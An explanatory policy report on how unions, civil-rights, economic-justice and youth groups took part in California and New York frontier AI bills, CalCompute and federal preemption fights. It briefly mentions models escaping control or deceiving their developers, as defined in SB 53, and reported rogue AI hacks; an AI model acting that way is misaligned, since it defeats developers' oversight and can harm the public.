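# Unions, civil-rights groups and progressives in the fights over state frontier AI bills and federal preemption

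## The bills, the groups and how state AI laws are made and overridden

In 2024, American states began writing laws for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's legislature passed one such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December. Illinois has since enacted a similar law requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Over the same years, members of Congress and the Trump administration repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

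The most visible backers of the state bills were safety advocates, organizations mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage from advanced AI. Unions, economic-justice groups, civil-rights groups, youth groups and progressive lawmakers also took part, but they were not always on the same side and often gave other bills higher priority. This is partly because "AI regulation" covers laws with quite different targets.

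### Three kinds of AI bill

A frontier AI bill puts safety, disclosure or incident-reporting duties on the developers of frontier models, which are models at or near the leading edge of capability. Legislators have mostly identified these models by the computing power used to train them. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, which few companies can afford to exceed.

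An algorithmic discrimination bill aims to prevent unequal treatment of protected groups by regulating automated decision systems, software that makes or shapes decisions about people in hiring, firing, lending or public benefits. It can bind the bank or landlord that uses the software as well as the firm that wrote it. The best-known example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), contrasted that law's focus on "high-risk" systems and their use with SB 53's focus on the developers of frontier models. Frontier bills are newer and rarer. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that most state AI laws and proposals deal with matters such as bias and discrimination.

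A workplace AI bill limits how employers use AI to monitor, manage, discipline or replace workers. Most of these employers do not train AI models themselves.

Suppose a developer trains a very large model. A bank uses it to sort loan applications, and a warehouse company uses it to decide which packers to discipline. The frontier bill applies to the developer, the discrimination bill applies to the bank and perhaps the developer, and the workplace bill applies to the warehouse company. Hiring software can fall under both discrimination and workplace bills, which is one reason unions and civil-rights groups often work on the same legislation.

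Frontier bills do not address most ordinary workplace harm. SB 53 covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A faulty scheduling system that caused ten thousand people to lose their jobs would fall well outside that definition.

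### What the frontier bills require

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both California bills, and SB 1047 was much the stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, would have required a developer to have three things in place before training a model: cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol that set out when it would use the shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model for "critical harm", and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and a later one up to 30 percent. For a model just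 over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security." The objection to cost and size did not last, as SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a test of company revenue. The two bills differ in how demanding their duties are.

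After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of its June 2025 report. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but lets them choose its content. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of a dangerous model. The bill had been stronger only weeks before it passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, late amendments meant to answer opponents dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the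 smallest company that counts as "large" under the law.

The RAISE Act exists in two versions. New York's legislature passed the first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. Its central rule resembled SB 1047's and prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to pass a replacement in the new year, which New York calls a chapter amendment. News reports and official statements from that December mostly describe the agreed version, but it was not yet law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law in March 2026. It repeals the June text and substitutes one that follows SB 53 closely,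 often word for word.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Model above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; developer has spent over $100 million on such training | Same as SB 53 |
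| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Shutdown capability; safety protocol; testing; yearly outside audit; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Safety protocol; test records; safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | SB 53's duties, with more detail in the framework; ownership statement; fees to fund a new state office |
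| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages also possible | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | None | None |
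| Status | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 19, 2025; since repealed and replaced | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

New York's final law is still somewhat stricter than California's. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, stressed its shorter reporting deadline, its higher fines for repeat violations and its new office, housed in the Department of Financial Services, that can write its own rules. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the law's safety and reporting duties, and injured workers and consumers cannot sue under the law.

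The whistleblower rules are the part of these bills that most resembles ordinary labor law. SB 1047 would have protected a wide range of people connected to a developer. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that the law promises more protection than it provides. That is a fair criticism of the new section, although other employees keep the general protection that California law already gives to people who report legal violations. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has some protection when reporting a violation of SB 53, but much less when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

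SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model acting on its own, or a failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody could easily fall outside this definition. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called the gap a mistake.

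Newsom has since moved back toward the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out in November and are still only proposals. They include state-set safety standards, mandatory outside testing and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom also signed two audit bills in 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit, as Moses (2026) explained in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

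### From co-sponsor to governor

Only a legislator can introduce a bill in California, but outside organizations often supply the idea, help draft the text and run the campaign. California calls these organizations sponsors, or co-sponsors when a bill has several. Elsewhere in the United States, "co-sponsor" usually means a legislator who has signed on to a colleague's bill, whom California calls a co-author. Floor analyses name the sponsors at the top, on a line marked "source". In the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), that line lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

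The bill then goes to committees that handle its subject, to a committee that reviews its cost, and to a vote of the full house. The second house repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house has to vote again before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but have not done so in decades, so a campaign that wins both houses may still depend on the governor's decision.

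SB 53 shows how much a bill can change before it passes. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists four committee votes in the Senate and a 37 to 0 floor vote in May 2025, then four committee votes in the Assembly, a 59 to 7 floor vote on September 12 and a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 the next day. The May floor vote was on a smaller bill, without the transparency duties that are now the core of the law. Wiener added those on July 9, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

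Organizations' positions have the same problem, because each one applies to the version of the bill that was current when the organization wrote in. Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill, and most analyses end with a support register, which lists the organizations on record for and against. The register is the best single source on who backed what, but it can be out of date. The committee staff who analyzed SB 53 that September warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) noted support from labor organizations in April 2024. At that point the bill still required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, a requirement that was gone by August.

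A register also doesn't measure effort, since a union that sent one letter and a union that lobbied for months each get one line. A missing name means only that the organization has no recorded position, because opponents are listed separately, including those with qualified positions such as "oppose unless amended". Many large unions and civil-rights groups are absent from the registers of many bills because they follow hundreds at a time and write letters on only a few.

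### How Washington can override a state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can pass a statute that bars states from regulating a given subject. This is called express preemption. Its effect depends on how the statute defines the subject and whether Congress replaces the state rules with a federal one. The moratorium proposed in 2025 was express preemption with an end date. It would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period, initially ten years, without a comparable federal law to replace them. A funding condition leaves a state law valid but withholds federal money from a state that keeps or enforces it. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order but can use other tools. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 relied on Justice Department lawsuits against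 state AI laws and on cuts to federal broadband funding, as Andrews described in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

SB 53 contains an express preemption clause against local governments. It voids any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The clause is narrow enough that a city ordinance on hiring software would survive. A federal clause could be just as narrow, displacing SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leaving discrimination and workplace laws in place, or it could cover every state law that regulates AI. Unions and civil-rights groups have far more to lose under the broad version, and much of the later bargaining is about whether the clause would be narrow or broad.

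Both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also defer to federal incident-reporting rules if the state agency in charge finds those rules at least as strict as its own. This treats federal law as a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the kind of preemption the AI industry has sought would stop states from going further.

### The main organizations

- Economic Security California Action campaigns for cash support for low-income households and for limits on corporate power. It co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.
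- Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began as a youth movement on AI and also co-sponsored both bills.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety advocate, was the third co-sponsor of SB 1047.
- The Secure AI Project, another safety advocate, was the third co-sponsor of SB 53.
- The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of American unions. Its California body is widely known as the California Labor Federation.
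- The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) represents health care, janitorial and public workers.
- SAG-AFTRA represents actors, voice performers and broadcasters.
- The Teamsters represent truck drivers and warehouse workers, among others.
- North America's Building Trades Unions is the umbrella body of the building trades, the construction unions whose members build data centers.
- The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a national coalition of civil-rights organizations.
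- Chamber of Progress and TechNet are technology industry groups. The first opposed SB 53 and the second opposed it unless amended.
- Leading the Future is a political committee that opposes state AI rules and announced that it would target Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, in his run for Congress.

### Timeline

- April 2, 2024: SB 1047 has its hearing in the California Senate Judiciary Committee.
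- August 29, 2024: The California legislature gives SB 1047 final passage.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes it.
- January 7, 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- May 22, 2025: The US House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- June 12, 2025: Both houses of New York's legislature pass the RAISE Act.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate strips the moratorium from the budget bill, 99 to 1.
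- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a year to the day after his veto.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- December 19, 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The White House urges Congress to preempt state AI laws, as the law firm Cooley noted in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On March 27 Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
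- September 18, 2026: Newsom orders new AI safety plans after a series of incidents with rogue models.
- November 18, 2026: California publishes the resulting recommendations, including shutdown authority.

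## Economic-justice groups as co-sponsors in California

Economic Security California Action backed SB 1047 from the day Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, but it did not present the bill mainly as protection against catastrophe. Its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), opens with the public computing cluster the bill would create and only later turns to safety testing. In it, the group's director, Teri Olle, objected that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market and argued that the cost of computing power kept people with promising ideas in science and medicine from pursuing them.

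Over the next seven months, Olle built this into a general case for regulating frontier developers. Olle argued that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the people who run them decide how much risk everyone else bears, while they and their investors keep the profits. In a June 2024 statement from Economic Security Project Action (2024), Olle accused technology companies of using "their monopoly power and massive budgets" to sway lawmakers against the bill, and cited the internet and social media as evidence that self-regulation fails. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Olle urged Newsom to sign the bill so that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" and their investors could not decide what was safe for millions of people.

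This argument doesn't depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is. People who think the danger is remote can still object to a company being the only judge of its own product, much as people who have never had food poisoning support restaurant inspections. The argument also makes the duties in the frontier bills look like ordinary corporate accountability. A company must write down how it manages a danger, follow what it wrote, and not punish employees who report that it didn't.

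The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the argument some support in its analysis of SB 53. The committee's staff wrote that high costs leave a few large companies in control of the frontier market, and that this compounds other risks because a flaw in one widely used model can affect hospitals and banks at the same time. But the staff also listed market concentration and labor disruption among the systemic risks of AI, and SB 53 covers neither. SB 53 also lacks the requirement for fair and transparent pricing that was in SB 1047 as introduced, which was the closest that bill came to competition law.

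Some opponents used the worry about concentration against SB 1047. Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna argued that it could stifle open-source AI, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Where Things Stand*. Openly released models let small companies build products without renting access from a large one. The bill's $100 million threshold exempted start-ups from its duties, which answers part of the objection, but a start-up could still lose out if a large developer stopped releasing its models for fear of penalties. The frontier bills' main measure against concentration was CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

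### From guaranteed income to AI

Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, the advocacy arm of the national Economic Security Project. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes launched the project with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren. It is best known for supporting guaranteed income, regular cash payments that people can spend as they choose. It backed early pilots in Stockton, California, and among mothers in Mississippi, and since 2017 it has moved more than $15 million into pilots, campaigns and related work. In 2021 it campaigned with the Biden administration for the expanded Child Tax Credit, which gave families cash payments for their children.

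AI was in the background of this work from early on. Foster recalled in Inside Philanthropy's *Who's Helping Push the Idea of a Basic Income* that the technology leaders who revived basic income were thinking decades ahead "about the problem of automation." The organization has also long been concerned about concentrated wealth. Economic Security Project Action describes unreliable work and "the concentration of wealth in too few hands" as threats to the American social contract, a view that is easily compatible with an argument about who controls AI.

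The group has the donor base of a progressive economic-policy group, but an unusual amount of its early money came from Silicon Valley. Besides Hughes, early donors included the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, according to *Why Do Big Tech Givers Like Guaranteed Income So Much*. The Ford, Kresge and Robert Wood Johnson foundations gave later. The grants described in the Hewlett Foundation's *Economic Security Project* paid for a campaign for Direct File, the federal government's free tax-filing service, and for a summit on a "post-neoliberal" economy.

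### What each co-sponsor brought

SB 1047's three co-sponsors argued for the bill in different ways in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund talked about safety testing and months of negotiation with industry, academics and open-source developers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice called the bill forward-thinking protection against potential harms. Olle said it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power."

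The three groups differed more sharply a month later in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint response from Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" because catastrophic threats might arrive quickly. Gandhi spoke of young people inheriting a world that bears "the costs of what gets broken along the way." Olle saw the veto as evidence for the original complaint, since a rich industry had defended "a hands-off regulatory environment and exponential profit margins."

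That joint release also lists the wider coalition: more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, at least 100 youth leaders, over 180 artists, several unions, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. It does not credit any of them to a particular co-sponsor, so it doesn't establish whether the safety group recruited the scientists and the economic-justice group the unions. Reporters who wanted to interview the professors, the former OpenAI employees or the actors had to write to an address at the Center for AI Safety, so the safety side ran at least that part of the campaign.

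The Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor of SB 53, is interested in direct oversight of developers. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside praised California's November 2026 recommendations, including one for mandatory evaluators inside companies (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). Economic Security California Action was thus the only co-sponsor of either bill whose main field was economic policy, and its clearest contribution to both is CalCompute.

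### CalCompute

A computing cluster links thousands of specialized AI chips to work on one job, such as training a model, and a cloud service lets customers use the cluster remotely. Most organizations that need this much computing power rent it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?*, and some of these companies also have an interest in the success of particular AI developers. Microsoft gave OpenAI preferential access to its computers, and Amazon did the same for Anthropic. A public cluster would belong to the state or a public university and have rules about who could use it and for what.

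Progressives had several reasons to like the public computing cluster. It resembled things they already defended, and Foster called computing power "the highway system of the AI revolution." Olle called the cluster a "public option", a term from the American health insurance debate for a government plan that competes with private ones. Wiener promised access for start-ups, researchers and community groups. The cluster also offered benefits to organized labor. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, reserves three of the 14 seats on the planning body for unions and calls for recommendations on how the cluster could give priority to the existing public-sector workforce.

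A public cluster's power to reduce the dominance of the large companies depends on its size, which the statute does not specify. The UC CalCompute Coalition estimates that the federal government's pilot has about 5,000 high-end chips with a combined speed of 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. At full speed, the whole pilot would need about 26.5 million seconds, or roughly ten months, to perform the 10^26 operations that California uses as its frontier threshold, and real clusters run well below full speed. A cluster of that size could train smaller models and help outsiders test large ones, but it would not make California a competitor to OpenAI or Google.

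When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to its safety rules. Wiener brought back the bill's computing cluster, CalCompute, almost unchanged in SB 53, alongside protections for whistleblowers. In April 2025, Economic Security California Action (2025) described SB 53 as containing only those two items and expected it to clear a committee that day without debate.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 did not order the state to build CalCompute. The version of SB 1047 summarized in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* would have set up a consortium to write a plan by January 2026, but only if the legislature set aside money for it. SB 53 postponed the deadline by a year and kept the funding condition, so legislators could vote for CalCompute without voting to spend money on it.

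As of early December 2026, the state has neither funded nor built it.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legislature sets aside money for the planning work | Not done; the 2026 budget left it out |
| State officials and legislative leaders appoint the 14 members | Not done; they cannot do so without the money |
| The consortium sends its plan to the legislature by January 1, 2027 | An independent group is writing a report instead |
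| Legislature decides whether to pay for a cluster | Not yet before it |
| The cluster opens, if possible within the University of California | No date |

The independent group grew out of a coalition of University of California students, alumni and faculty. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop (*California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026) that after the May budget review left CalCompute out, the group formed a consortium itself, with the "blessing" of the Government Operations Agency. It has researchers from seven California universities and expects to report by January 1. But it is not the body the statute describes. The Speaker of the Assembly has appointed no union representatives to it, and the coalition's published list of partners includes no union. It also has very little money. In a fundraising appeal, CalCompute, the nonprofit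 behind the effort, asked for $3,700 for language models to help with the writing and $10,000 to rent computing power.

California's public institutions keep buying from the companies that CalCompute would offer an alternative to. In June 2026 Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the University of California announced another deal with OpenAI in late November. The university is also considering its own AI network but has made no formal proposal, while the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million next year to develop one.

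CalCompute's best prospect is now as a resource for safety testing. The state's November recommendations call for a publicly owned cluster that independent researchers could use to test advanced models, StateScoop reported. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, which check models for safety, would fund it. Developers do not yet have to hire such an organization, so a surcharge would probably raise little unless the legislature also made verification mandatory. The purpose has also narrowed since 2024, when the main selling point was access for people whom the market had priced out. Romo supports the recommendations but said that communities want some control over the technology and that oversight is "such a small aspect" of what they want.

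### Whether the alliance is progressive cover

A skeptic on the left could argue that donors who care about catastrophic risk set the agenda and an economic-justice group made it look progressive. On this view, safety advocates wanted a law about catastrophic risk, and it helped in a Democratic legislature to have a partner who talked about monopoly and the public good. The partner got CalCompute in return. The safety duties took effect in January 2026, but there is still no money to write a plan for CalCompute.

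None of the Economic Security Project's donors named above is known mainly for funding work on catastrophic AI risk. If the co-sponsors did draw on different donors, that counts against the charge, because a group that didn't depend on money from AI-safety donors had less reason to back someone else's bill. But the donor lists can't settle the matter, because they cover the national organization, partly in its early years, and not the budget of the California campaign.

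The group's own record is better evidence. In April 2025, on the day SB 53 was due in committee, Olle was also there to testify for AB 325, a bill against software that helps companies coordinate prices for housing and groceries. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both bills and presented them as one fight against corporate control of algorithms. AB 325 has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and SB 53 then consisted of CalCompute and whistleblower protection. The group had therefore joined a bill built largely around its own priority, and Wiener added the safety disclosures later. Support has also gone the other way, with Encode and Secure AI both partners in the coalition campaigning for CalCompute's funding.

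The charge seems wrong about motive but has some merit about results. Economic Security California Action has won rules that make a few powerful companies disclose more, which it has reason to value under its own argument. It has not yet won anything that makes those companies less dominant. That could change in 2027, though the early signs are mixed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra responded to the November recommendations by promising to work quickly with the legislature to write their main safety rules into law, but the statement published by the Governor of California does not mention a public cluster.

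## Youth-led groups that link AI justice and catastrophic risk

Encode, the only youth-led co-sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, began as a campaign against algorithms that score criminal defendants. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15. Three years later the group was arguing that lawmakers should address discrimination and catastrophic risk together.

*AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute to Senate leader Chuck Schumer and seven other members of Congress, rejected "the false choice" between addressing documented harms and catastrophic threats. The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, had called that March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter proposed a federal license for general-purpose models and for risky uses of narrower ones. Independent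 evaluators would check for bias, manipulation, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was both fair and safe before releasing it.

These groups reason that both kinds of harm have the same cause. A developer decides when its system is ready, holds most of the evidence about what the system does, and profits from an early release, while the people harmed by its mistakes have no say. This is true whether the mistake is a biased answer or a recipe for a weapon. If so, duties to test, disclose and pay for damage should reduce both dangers, and campaigning separately weakens groups that face the same lobbyists.

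The argument is strongest for general-purpose models, where one company's choices affect everything from sexual deepfakes to cyberattacks. It is weaker for the problem Encode began with. In the bail dispute, state lawmakers wanted to require the scores and judges would have used them, so stricter rules for OpenAI would not have helped a defendant in Los Angeles. Encode conceded in its 2024 platform that even an unbiased system can do harm when police use it in neighborhoods they already overpolice. Laws aimed at developers don't prevent that harm, which is one reason many civil-rights groups put anti-discrimination bills first.

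Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had a different worry. After a Senate hearing on AI, she told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" and that industry figures who dwell on future systems also postpone accountability. Encode's letter addressed the second point by asking for immediate checks on present harms. The first is harder to dismiss, because SB 53, the law Encode went on to co-sponsor, lets developers write their own safety frameworks and doesn't cover discrimination.

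### From bail scores to frontier models

In November 2020 Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have abolished cash bail and made courts use risk assessments instead. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Research had found that they reproduce biases of race, age and class, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Voters rejected the measure, with 56 percent against it. Encode Justice had signed a coalition statement opposing it, published by Human Rights Watch (2020), alongside the racial-justice group Color of Change and the Los Angeles County public defenders' union. Encode Justice was only a few months old at the time and probably had little effect on the result. The American Bar Association attributed the defeat to an "unlikely marriage" of civil-rights groups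 and the cash bail industry.

For the next few years, the group mostly worked on surveillance and bias. One member told Boston University's antiracism center that members showed lawmakers how facial recognition fails. Its North Carolina chapter lobbied the town of Cary to adopt a model bill on police surveillance, members told the digital-rights group EFF. An older list of work on Encode's website includes testimony to state legislatures and city councils supporting limits on facial recognition, and AI classes for underserved young people in Chicago.

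In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, Revanur described how her views had changed. In 2020 she expected people to hand important decisions to systems that weren't good enough. Friends failed to persuade her that much more capable AI was the larger danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college, and using it every day convinced her that she had been wrong about how far the technology would go. Her main fear now is that society is "greatly underestimating and underpreparing for AI capabilities."

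In May 2024 the group issued its most balanced statement of its aims, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which made 22 demands of governments and companies. They included public impact assessments and audits for systems that affect people's rights, a way for victims to seek redress, a global retraining fund and a treaty against autonomous weapons. Only three were mainly about the most powerful models, and one of those called for mandatory evaluations and liability for negligent developers. The signers came from both camps and included Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe.

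Encode has since dropped "Justice" from its name, and the balance of its work has shifted. The biographies on its 2026 staff page mention SB 53, the RAISE Act, the fight against federal preemption, limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems, chatbot companions for children, and the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent. None of them mentions bail, policing, hiring or lending. Encode still works on present harms, but now mostly those affecting children and victims of deepfakes.

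### Work on the three bills

California's co-sponsor system gave Encode unusual access. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the group was present for many of the negotiations on SB 1047 and SB 53. She said it also did a lot of work on SB 1047 "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" and coordinating letters of support.

Young people's part in that campaign is harder to measure. The joint release after Newsom's veto mentions 100 youth leaders but names no youth organization except Encode. In the wider campaign, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office that September, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition run by Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

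Of her work on SB 53, Revanur is proudest of keeping the rules on internal use, which apply when a company runs a model in-house without releasing it. She said industry wanted them removed from the bill. The rules matter because the most capable models are often unavailable to the public. But the win was partial. According to the California Legislature's September 2025 committee analysis, late amendments removed companies' risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures, and the summaries that go to the state are confidential.

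Encode also had to give up independent audits, which Revanur called central to the original bill. She defends SB 53 as the strongest bill Newsom would have signed at the time, and says a first law makes the next one easier. She pointed to Illinois, whose legislature passed an audit requirement that same week in May 2026. That is decent evidence that SB 53 did not keep other states from going further, though it doesn't show that Illinois would have waited if California hadn't acted.

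New York gives outside groups no formal role like California's, so Encode's contribution to the RAISE Act is less clear. Encode's staff page credits Adam Billen, now co-executive director, with helping to advance the bill, while Revanur credited its legislative sponsors for their leadership. Since the two laws passed, the group has pressed both states to staff the new offices with experts and fund them properly. It also monitors whether companies comply. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its published plan. OpenAI replied that the model lacked the autonomy that would trigger the requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, rejected that reading and accused the company of refusing to "admit they didn't follow their plan".

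### OpenAI's subpoena

By then Encode and OpenAI had clashed in public. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, and in early 2025 Encode filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. That August, while the legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI served two subpoenas. One was served on Encode, and *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that the second was addressed to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered the second to Calvin's home at dinnertime.

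Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill, then accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Encode had never received money from Musk or spoken to him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are routine for anyone who joins a lawsuit, and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying a safety group to side with Musk. Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards.

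Kwon published the list of demands, and *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is highly critical of the company, reproduced it in full. Five of the nine demands concerned links with Musk, and some of those also covered Meta or the Future of Life Institute. One concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader demands for the identity of every Encode funder with dates and amounts, all documents about OpenAI's corporate structure, and all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI."

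Kwon explained the last of these by saying that lawyers start with the word "all" and then negotiate. Many subpoenas do work that way, and it was fair to ask about Musk's money once Encode had filed its brief. But his explanation doesn't show why a dispute over OpenAI's conversion required a critic's messages about a state safety bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had itself asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the bill if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

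Encode was one of several nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) found that at least seven had disclosed subpoenas, and that one reportedly had to look for documents about SB 1047, which had been dead for almost a year. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see the relevance of such requests and that answering them would be expensive. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. The Midas Project, a one-person watchdog, could not get legal insurance after receiving a subpoena. Meanwhile, a judge in the Musk case had begun to reconsider how much evidence OpenAI could seek, citing the scope of its demands.

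Encode objected and refused to give OpenAI any documents. In October 2025 Kwon wrote that discovery, the stage for gathering evidence, had closed and "that's that." Some OpenAI staff were unhappy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the company risked becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

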